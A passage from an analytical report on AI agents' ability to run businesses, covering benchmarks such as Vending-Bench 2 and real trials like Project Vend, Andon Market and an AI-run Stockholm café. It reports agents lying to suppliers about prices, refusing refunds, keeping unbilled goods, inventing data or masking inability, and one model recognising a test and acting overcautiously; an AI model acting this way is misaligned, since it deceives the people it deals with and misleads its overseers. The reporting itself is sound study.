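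Newsroom America describes two of the tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing a test for METR is like creating a business in that the design has value only if somebody wants it. But an experienced researcher from outside METR might also propose mostly tests that its staff had already considered or could not use, so the models may have lacked knowledge of METR's priorities rather than judgement. This explanation fits the philosophy task less well, since a model can read the whole argument it has to score. The result of that task depends on whose scores count as correct, because philosophers disagree.

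A model with a long time horizon may also lack the knowledge a job requires. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the horizon to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in that time, not an experienced employee. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Results from real workplaces are consistent with this warning. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam adds that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than projections from METR's plot implied.

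The recent acceleration in AI progress may also be limited to some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers.

### Documenting and improving a process

People who redesign work for a living usually document a process, look for faults in it and propose changes. *WONDERBREAD* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) tests models on these steps, using 2,928 recordings of people doing 598 tasks on websites, such as updating an order in an online shop. Models had to write a procedure from a recording, answer questions about it, judge whether an attempt had succeeded and correct a faulty procedure.

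The models of the time were good at describing work. The best ones recalled 88% of the steps in a recording. They were much worse at checking whether someone had completed the task correctly, with F1 scores below 0.3. An F1 score combines precision, the share of a model's positive judgements that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

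Suppose a model looks for the repair firm's visits in which the technician skipped a safety check. If half of the visits it flags did skip the check, and it finds a fifth of all the visits that did, its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.29. A manager could not rely on it to find where the process goes wrong.

Models have improved a great deal since early 2024, so these scores are out of date. The test's design has a more lasting limitation, because improving a procedure in *WONDERBREAD* means making the document describe the recorded work more accurately. A model could describe perfectly how the dispatcher schedules two visits without noticing that photographs would make the first one unnecessary.

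AutomationBench, a newer test, measures how well models automate business workflows. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives scores of 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 41.4%. The order was different on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, where Fable 5.2 came first, then Astra, then Carbon. So even skill at automating office processes does not simply follow coding skill. A high score on AutomationBench would not show that a model can decide which workflow an organisation should have, which is harder to score than automating a workflow somebody has already chosen.

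A better test of redesign could give the agent a simulated firm with a problem whose cause is hidden. For example, the designers might have missing parts cause second visits, give the agent misleading complaints about careless technicians, and let it read records and question simulated staff. They would then run the agent's new process through a season the agent had not seen, so a convincing report alone would earn it nothing. The main weakness would be that technicians played by language models might accept a pay cut far more readily than real ones.

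### Workflows made of software

AI systems already succeed at redesigning the workflows inside AI products. Many of these products work in several steps, such as drafting an answer, criticising it and choosing between versions. A program determines the steps and their order, so a model can redesign the workflow by rewriting the program.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) used this idea. A model writes the code for a new agent and tests it, and the system stores the design in an archive that the model consults when it writes the next agent. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches through possible workflows as a chess program searches through moves, spending more time on promising branches. Its workflows scored an average of 5.7% higher on six benchmarks than those of existing methods.

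Both methods look for the workflow W that gives the highest value of

(1/n) × [score(W, x₁) + … + score(W, xₙ)]

where x₁ to xₙ are the test cases. A computer can run every candidate on the same cases and discard the bad ones without harm. Each step also does what the program tells it to do. Redesign is then a programming task with a score, and a good coding agent should be good at it.

The repair firm could use such a search to build software that identifies a fault from a photograph. With 500 photographs of appliances whose faults it knew, it could compare 200 arrangements of the steps in an afternoon. But the firm has no such photographs before it changes its booking process, because it hasn't asked customers for them. Its records describe the old process, so they can't show how many customers would send a usable photograph.

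People also react to a redesign. The technicians may say that diagnoses from the office are unreliable, and customers may book with a rival that asks fewer questions. Even an agent that programs well and runs on a fast computer would have to discover these reactions from a few trials or predict them from what it knows about people.

The line between the two cases moves as software takes over more steps. If agents eventually did the repair firm's booking, diagnosis and ordering, a coding agent could rearrange those three steps on test data, and only the technicians' work and the customers' behaviour would remain outside the program.

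### A simulated vending business

The AI testing company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to find out whether a model can run a small business for a long time. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which works as follows:

1. The model receives $500 and a vending machine at a fixed place in San Francisco. It pays a fee of $2 a day, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.
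2. It searches the internet for suppliers and orders by email. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or change an offer after luring the model in. Deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business.
3. The goods arrive at a storage space, and the model moves them to the machine.
4. The simulation works out sales from the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. The model has to collect cash from the machine and deal with customers who want refunds.
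5. After one simulated year, the score is the bank balance. Unsold stock counts for nothing.

A year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. A model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, so avoiding bankruptcy requires some trade but not much skill.

Profit depends heavily on the price of supplies. As an invented example, suppose a machine sells ten cans a day at $2 each. If the cans cost $1 each, the daily profit before the fee is $10. If a careless buyer pays $1.40 each, it is $6. Paying 40% more for supplies therefore cuts profit by 40%, even though customers see no difference. Andon Labs finds that the most successful models get good prices, by negotiating persistently or changing suppliers, and keep using their tools at a steady rate all year.

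Failures have changed as models have improved. The Decoder reports that in the original Vending-Bench, all models had runs in which they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into repetitive "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. An agent might treat an order as delivered before it had arrived, and then get stuck. A larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) did not prevent this.

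Models later made more ordinary business mistakes. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too much. It paid one supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to be out of business. The model also bought soda at $2.40 a can.

Fable 5.2 made nearly the opposite mistake. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier closed, it suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution, since the model also had trouble keeping track of things.

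These are some of the results for recent models, with the September figures from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the November ones from 新智元:

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
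| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

The last column uses Andon Labs' estimate, given in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, of what a strong human strategy could earn in a year. It assumes good play and is not an average of people's actual results, so a typical beginner might earn far less. Record scores have risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, starting from Carbon's result, they would reach $63,000 in a little under five years, though a model that found a much better strategy could shorten this considerably.

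The balance also excludes model fees, which are about $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting them reduces Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. A founder with one machine would care about the difference in fees, especially as the models' results vary by more than that from run to run.

A high balance does not always reflect good business. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. It also refused to give customers refunds. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had not charged for. A real firm that did these things could lose its suppliers or face a lawsuit, but in the simulation it may end the year richer. Astra came second without lying, so a high score does not require it.

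Vending-Bench 2 tests only the last part of business creation, which is running the business. The model does not have to find something customers will pay for, choose a location, hire anyone or persuade a bank to open an account. Demand follows a rule that the designers wrote in advance, so the model can learn it by trying different prices. Real customers are less predictable. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models chose and ran 15 real businesses, and all 15 businesses lost money.

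### Paid projects

Other researchers have tested models on work that people normally do for pay. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. At launch, they judged the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professional in 83% of comparisons.

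The *Remote Labor Index* by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) uses 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design, which took the original freelancers about 29 hours on average. In 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Drops New Fable At 20% Discount* (2026) lists much higher scores from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

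Fable 5.2 did better than its predecessor on every test here with comparable scores for both models. It gained 23.4 percentage points on the Remote Labor Index and 13.6 on FrontierSWE v2, and its vending balance was 78% higher. Improvement in a single ability would explain this, but so would more training on each kind of work. Opus 5.5 fits the first explanation less well, since it earned less from vending than the older Opus 5.

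*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best overall result but did badly at software engineering. The fields average only about 19 tasks each, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could change a model's rank in any one field.

Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and prefer fields where advanced AI is most valuable. This makes GDPx more useful for following the best models but less representative of ordinary work, such as a small business owner filling in insurance forms.

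All these tests begin after a customer has decided what to do, written a brief and agreed to pay.

Models can rank differently depending on whether their finished work is scored against a checklist or by overall preference. Franzen reports that on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often than Opus 5.5 but came slightly behind in head-to-head comparisons, by 1,785 points to 1,800. The gap is tiny: under the usual formula for such ratings, evaluators would prefer the work of Opus 5.5 about 52% of the time. Still, training that rewards only meeting the checklist would not necessarily produce the work that a client prefers.

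### Agents that work by writing programs

Coding skill can help with such projects directly if agents do them by writing programs. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) examined this in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* by giving people and agents the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They recorded what each did on the computer and used software to turn the recordings into sequences of steps.

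People mostly worked through the menus and windows of ordinary applications, while agents wrote code for nearly everything, even visual tasks such as designing a company's website. The agents finished 88.3% faster than people and cost 90.4 to 96.2% less, but their work was worse. They sometimes invented data or used an advanced tool to hide that they could not do what the task required.

This is good evidence that agents use code even for work that has little to do with programming. It doesn't show how much they gain from using it, because that would require a comparison with agents that can't run programs. The agents may also have chosen code because their training made them good at it, even where another method would have produced better work.

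The results suggest where this way of working fails. An agent at the repair firm could write a program that sorts 5,000 past visits by appliance and missing part in a few seconds, but writing a program would not make a blurred model number in a customer's photograph readable. If the agent filled in a plausible number, it could send a technician out with the wrong part, and the mistake would be harder to notice in a neat spreadsheet.

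The agents in the experiment date from 2025, so current ones probably make fewer such errors. The large rise in Remote Labor Index scores supports this, as many of the index's projects require visual work. But higher scores on finished projects could come from agents becoming better at programming, at seeing or at recognising when their work is poor.

### Accuracy and reliability

A business also depends on how often its work goes wrong and what happens when it does. Narayanan's group at Princeton measured this reliability separately from accuracy. His keynote in AI as Normal Technology divides it into four parts. Consistency means that an agent succeeds every time at a task it can do. Robustness means that it still succeeds when its surroundings change slightly. Calibration means that it can tell afterwards whether it succeeded. Operational safety concerns how much damage a failure does,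 which could range from a correctable mistake to the deletion of the firm's only customer list.

The group used two benchmarks to test models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

The two scales are not equivalent, so comparing them requires care. A rise in reliability from 85% to 95%, for instance, would have eliminated two thirds of the failures. Neither benchmark involved running a company. Still, the measurements show that a large gain in average success can leave an agent about as unpredictable as before.

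Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in value. Suppose the repair firm receives ten equally common kinds of request. One agent handles seven kinds perfectly and always fails at the other three. Another has a 70% chance of handling each request correctly, whatever its kind. Both are 70% accurate, but the firm could let the first agent handle its seven kinds alone and give the rest to the dispatcher, while it could not safely leave the second agent unsupervised on any kind of request.

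Coding reduces the harm from this unpredictability, because an agent can often test its work and start again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^m

When p is 70%, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 99.2%. The test picks out a successful attempt, and the software's users never see the others. An agent negotiating with an insurer can't discard a bad email after sending it, so its second attempt begins with the insurer already annoyed.

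An agent can therefore look dependable at coding and undependable at business, even though its intelligence is the same, because the conditions of the work are different. This weakens both the argument that failure in business shows a general intelligence gap and the forecast that success in coding will soon carry over to business.

The time horizon also depends strongly on how reliable the model has to be, as Epoch AI points out. If k is 1 in the formula for METR's curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of 6.75 hours at 80% and about 16 minutes at 99%. The real curve may have a different slope and may not be accurate this far from 50%, so the 16-minute figure is only an illustration.

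If an agent running a firm had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of making an error that ruined it, the firm would have a 69% chance (0.999^365) of surviving a year. If better calibration let the agent catch nine out of ten of those errors in time to prevent the damage, the chance would rise to 96%, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many errors.

Running a business without supervision therefore also requires reliability, but reliability need not be a separate ability. The same advances that make a model more accurate might eventually make it more consistent and better at detecting its mistakes. Human managers are unreliable too, and firms survive because partners, accountants and customers catch many of their errors. Agents could check one another in the same way if they did not all make the same mistake.

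For this reason, business simulations should report the spread of results. If one run of Vending-Bench 2 ended with $19,900 and another with $100, the arithmetic mean would be $10,000, but the geometric mean, the square root of their product, would be about $1,411. Andon Labs lets readers choose either. An investor with a hundred machines might prefer the arithmetic mean, while a founder with one machine and no savings should give more weight to the geometric mean.

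### Coding scores and business scores compared

Published scores on both FrontierSWE v2 and Vending-Bench 2 are available for five recent models. A rank correlation compares the models' order instead of their scores and, like an ordinary correlation, ranges from −1 to 1.

The coding scores for Fable 5.2, Astra and Carbon come from Franzen, the score for Opus 5.5 from Freedom Bunker, and the score for Fable 5.1 from Hindustan Times. In the table, d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

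| Model | FrontierSWE v2 | Coding rank | Vending-Bench 2 | Business rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 1 | $9,628 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 2 | $15,515 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 3 | $9,235 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 4 | $16,484 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3% | 5 | $5,422 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The values of d² add up to 14. For n models without ties, Spearman's formula for the rank correlation is

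ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. On this small sample, better coders have a slight tendency to earn more.

The result provides almost no evidence of a general relation. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 41 of those would give a correlation of 0.3 or higher, so chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about a third of the time. Only a correlation of 0.9 or more would pass the usual 5% test for a positive relation.

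Removing one model can also reverse the conclusion. The correlation across all five models is 0.3, but it falls to −0.4 without Fable 5.1 and rises to 0.8 without Carbon. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 differ by less than $400 in the business test, well within the variation between runs, and swapping their ranks lowers the five-model correlation to 0.1.

The correlation also depends on the choice of coding test. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a change to a program is good enough for a real project to accept. Four of the models have scores on it: Fable 5.2 (49.1%), Opus 5.5 (45.5%), Astra (42.8%) and Carbon (41.1%). The rank correlation between these scores and the models' vending results is −0.8. But Fable 5.2 ran at a very high effort setting, which lets a model work longer on a problem, while Carbon ran at a medium one. Carbon might have ranked higher at the same setting.

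A more convincing study would need many more models. If the true correlation were 0.3, researchers would need about 85 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Andon Labs' September leaderboard lists 63, and many of them are successive versions from the same companies. Adding old models would raise the number but also inflate the correlation. Researchers would learn more by comparing models released within a few months of one another, using the same effort settings and several business simulations not described in any of the models' training data.

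## Trials in which AI agents ran real businesses

Since 2025, a few companies have given agents real money and let them deal with real customers instead of the simulated ones in Vending-Bench. A single trial can prove that agents are able to do something, such as hire a barista, and can show in detail how a business goes wrong. It can't show how often agents would succeed, and it rarely shows why one failed, because the model, the tools, the location and the customers all change from one trial to the next. Most accounts also come from companies that sell or test AI, or from journalists, who have more reason to report a funny mistake than a delivery that arrived on time.

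### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs' staff restocked the refrigerator for an hourly fee and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent. The published instructions do not give the starting balance.

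Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it began taking pre-orders after a customer suggested it. But the shop lost money, most sharply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers, went much better. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had moved to newer models, but several other things changed as well:

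| Change | Kind of change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5, instead of 3.7 | Model | Better results overall, alongside all the other changes |
| Claudius could always see what each item had cost | Scaffold | Fewer weeks with a negative margin |
| Claudius had to research price and delivery time before making an offer | Scaffold | Higher prices and longer but more realistic waits |
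| A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive | Scaffold | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits |
| A third agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom goods | Scaffold | Decent profits on many of these goods |
| Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine | Equipment | A profit on some metal cubes |
| Staff grew tired of haggling | Customers | Less pressure for discounts |

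Anthropic counts the required research among the most effective changes, which suggests that the scaffold mattered a lot. To separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, the company would have had to test Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, serving similar customers.

Seymour Cash, a second agent that acted as chief executive, refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. In one message, it calculated the gap between $2,649.20 in sales and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Any recent model can write a program that subtracts two numbers, so the agent either had no way to run one or didn't try to.

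People still approved every purchase, because the agents had no access to a payment system. They also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and resolved the agents' problems with customers.

### A shop and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses to run. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from *The New York Times*) describes Andon Market, which opened on April 10. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. It gave Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a debit card and instructions to make a profit.

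Luna interviewed and hired the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna also designed the brand, picked the stock and set the prices and opening hours. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* (bzh.life), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, adds that Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them. Andon Labs obtained the permits and is the workers' legal employer. It guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgement alone.

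Accounts differ on how much of the shop Luna runs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and taking broken tools and strategic doubts to a "Board". But one of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum*, in remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), that it is almost as if he runs the store and an AI has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

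By September, Luna's balance had fallen to $60,000, which understates the loss. Five months' rent alone comes to $37,500, almost the whole drop, and the shop also had to pay for staff, stock and decoration. Sales can't have covered those other expenses, because they were far below the cost of running the model. Andon Labs presumably paid some of the bills from other funds.

Luna estimated that the shop would break even at about $500 a day. If that means sales, the figure looks too low. Rent is about $250 a day and one clerk working eight hours at $22 an hour costs $176, which leaves $74 for goods and all other expenses. But the founders never expected the shop to be lucrative, according to SFist (2026), so a capable human manager might have lost money there too. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that one of the founders, Lukas Petersson,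 said the parts that don't work are useful because they show how far away full automation is.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000. AP (2026) reports that Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona did more of the legal and administrative work than Luna did.

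PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of more than $4,000 in the first fourteen days, or nearly $290 a day. Mona, the AI running the café, charged one customer $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. If the $4,000 includes both deals, they made up almost a third of it.

Sales later fell, and on most days in November the café had fewer than ten purchases. Running the model often cost as much as the day's revenue or more (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). Many early customers had come because an AI ran the place, which gave most people a reason to visit only once. The trial had no comparison café with a human manager, a similar site and the same $21,000, so it can't show how much of the decline was due to Mona's management.

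### Firms that exist mainly as software

*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, a company where the journalist Evan Ratliff filled most posts with agents. Ratliff shared the top job with an agent called Kyle, and other agents headed technology, marketing and personnel. The agents ran on Lindy.AI, a commercial platform for AI employees. They handled daily operations, and their main goal was to create an app. Ratliff also hired a human intern and had an agent supervise the intern's work.

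HurumoAI's agents built a software product and held conversations without Ratliff. Scientific American says, with some irony, that they also became very good at LinkedIn posts. The agents could therefore program and write. Episode notes for Shell Game, Ratliff's podcast about the experiment, describe the company's launch and its search for financing. The trial is a poor test of whether the agents could have found customers, because the podcast gave HurumoAI publicity that an ordinary startup would not have had.

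Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, buys small online businesses and has a group of agents run them. Its system, Steve-001, launched in November 2026 and runs three businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's own figures, which show that monthly revenue has risen by 127.7% at one business since its purchase and is 3% below its earlier level at another. The third is too new to judge. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

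This is the best financial result among these trials, but it measures revenue, not profit, and a company can raise revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in. Small firms' revenue also varies a lot from month to month. The businesses already had products and customers when the agents took over, while Luna and Mona started without either.

Steve-001 also provides an example of workflow redesign. During a website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept passing the job back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to make the change. The system then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disagreements. This changed who makes which decisions, rather than just speeding up the existing steps. However, it affected only software agents, and no one had to agree to new terms of pay.

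### Why the agents failed

Some failures were errors of judgement about prices and people. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a refrigerator where staff could get it free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Luna ordered far too many candles. Willison (2026), citing Andon Labs' own account, reports that Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones spoiled too quickly.

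A better coding model could fix part of this by writing a program that rejects any price below cost. In Project Vend, showing Claudius what it had paid for each item served the same purpose, without a new model. Deciding what people on a particular street want to buy is harder to program, and a small business produces little data to analyse, so the feedback is less clear than coding agents usually get. If Mona's café makes eight sales a day, it makes 56 a week, give or take about seven by chance. Weekly sales would have to rise by more than a third from one week to the next before Mona could be reasonably sure that a new menu had helped.

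Other failures occurred because the agents lost track of orders, schedules or facts. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café, and on some days missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames Mona's limited context window, since Mona forgets earlier orders once they drop out of it. Luna's mistakes in the staff schedule forced the shop to close for three days. Claudius once invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, and the next day promised to deliver goods in person while wearing a blue blazer.

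Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna only gave warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

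A list of past orders would have prevented the napkin problem, and a short program could have compared arrival times with the schedule every week. Models could already write such programs in early 2026, and Mona had permission to ask for tools, but the agents didn't habitually notice when they needed one. A better coding model therefore might not have helped much. Luna's policy was still in its memory, but the agent didn't look for it until somebody told it to.

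Newer models had not removed the problem either. Luna ran on a later model than any Anthropic reported using in Project Vend. But it also had a much bigger job, with staff to manage, so the newer model may still have been better at keeping track.

Agents also let people talk them into bad deals. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount although they made up almost all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, it agreed to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. In the second phase, Claudius and Seymour Cash were about to fix a price for onions for delivery months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of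 the company had voted for that name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who tested both versions of the system, manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

So this weakness persisted after the model changed. Anthropic suspects it comes from training models to be helpful, which made the agents act more like friends who want to be nice than like traders. Better coding ability would not obviously help, since a coding agent is also supposed to do what its user asks. Stricter prompts reduced the discounts. The employees were trying to trick the agents, which ordinary customers would do less often, but a dishonest supplier could harm the business by tricking an agent just once.

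The last group of failures and limits has little to do with ability. Luna can't put goods on shelves, unlock the door or stop a shoplifter. When an employee reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café whose kitchen had no stove, as anyone standing in it would have seen. It suggested using the high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

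An agent cannot gain a legal identity or the ability to do physical work by getting better at coding. Lawmakers, banks and landlords can change what agents are allowed to do, and Mona's permits show that some official procedures are already open to agents backed by a company.

### Running a firm and founding one

Most of these agents took over after people had made the decisions that create a business:

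| Venture | What people settled first | What they left to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | The business, the site and most of the customers | Stock, prices and service |
| Andon Market | A physical shop, its address, its permits and its money | The kind of goods, design, hiring and prices |
| Andon Café | A café, its premises and its money | Permits, contracts, hiring and suppliers |
| HurumoAI | The company and the goal of creating an app | Daily operations |
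| Steve-001 | Established products and customers | Operations, with human approval for major decisions |

Luna and Mona did some of the work of setting up a business, but neither made the decision to open a shop or a café. Running one successfully would therefore not have shown that an agent can find a business opportunity.

A small project called Running Unattended comes closer. A person opened the accounts that an AI legally can't open, supplied a prepaid card with $100 on it and set a target of $10,000 in revenue within 60 days. The agent, Tally, then chose what to build, what to charge and where to look for customers. The project's public log is *A business with nobody at the desk*. Tally decided to sell a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, and needed to sell 257 copies to reach the target. It had 24 visitors on the second day and had made no sales by the end of that day.

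Two days are too few to judge the business, but the choice of product is informative. Tally sold a description of its own setup, the material most readily available to it, before it had evidence that anybody wanted one. It looked for competitors only after writing eleven chapters, and found another AI selling similar kits. That AI had been running for about 200 days, and its site still showed $0 in revenue. Tally recorded this as evidence against its plan and listed some alternatives. A sensible human founder would have done the same, but might have checked for competitors before writing the product.

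Publicity about self-running firms contains much stronger claims than these records support. In The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026), the investor Helena Gagern describes an entrepreneur whose startup had a drug in animal testing but no employees. Agents had supposedly driven everything, including the choice of disease, which would mean they found the opportunity as well as pursued it. But the account is second-hand and the company is unnamed. The drug was still in animal tests, so it had no paying patients, and the entrepreneur was present throughout. The article's other example is an agent that manages a laboratory build with a budget of about $500,000. The agent follows a method that its two founders had worked out by building two laboratories themselves.

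Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K* is an interview with Ben Cera, whose AI product offers to run its users' companies. It opens with an advertisement in which the owner of an air-conditioning business praises the service. When the interviewer asks whether the owner is a real person, Cera talks about a new feature that lets the AI run advertisements. The $689,000 in the title is evidence that the product works only to the extent that it comes from the users' companies selling to their own customers. Subscriptions from people who hope to own a self-running company would show only that Cera can sell the idea. Andon Labs now also offers Pion, a system for running any company autonomously, which it announced while Luna's shop was still losing money.

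To check such claims, an outsider would need the accounts, the hours that people spent on the business and the number of similar ventures that failed. No venture with a public record is a profitable firm that an agent conceived and founded with little human direction. The largest set of attempts is still Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, in which all 15 attempts lost money. If the attempts were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%. It is also weaker evidence against the agents than it may seem, because there is no human comparison. If each of 15 human beginners with the same resources had a 15% chance of making a profit, all 15 would still lose money about 9% of the time.

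## What data from firms and founders show

People still run most businesses that use AI. These businesses far outnumber AI-run shops like Andon Market, so data on them are less affected by a single bad location or napkin order. If good coding supplied most of what firms need, AI's gains in coding should have led to more finished products, reorganised work and new companies. Economists have looked for these effects in programmers' records, surveys of firms and experiments with founders. Their data measure what people achieve with AI, which may be more or less than AI could achieve alone.

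### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They studied more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tool: autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on a task alone. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because an apparent non-user in the same week might have been using AI privately. They compared how far each developer's output moved from its previous average.

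A commit is a saved set of changes to a program. A pull request proposes changes to a project, usually so that a colleague can review them, and a release is a numbered version packaged for users. These are the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
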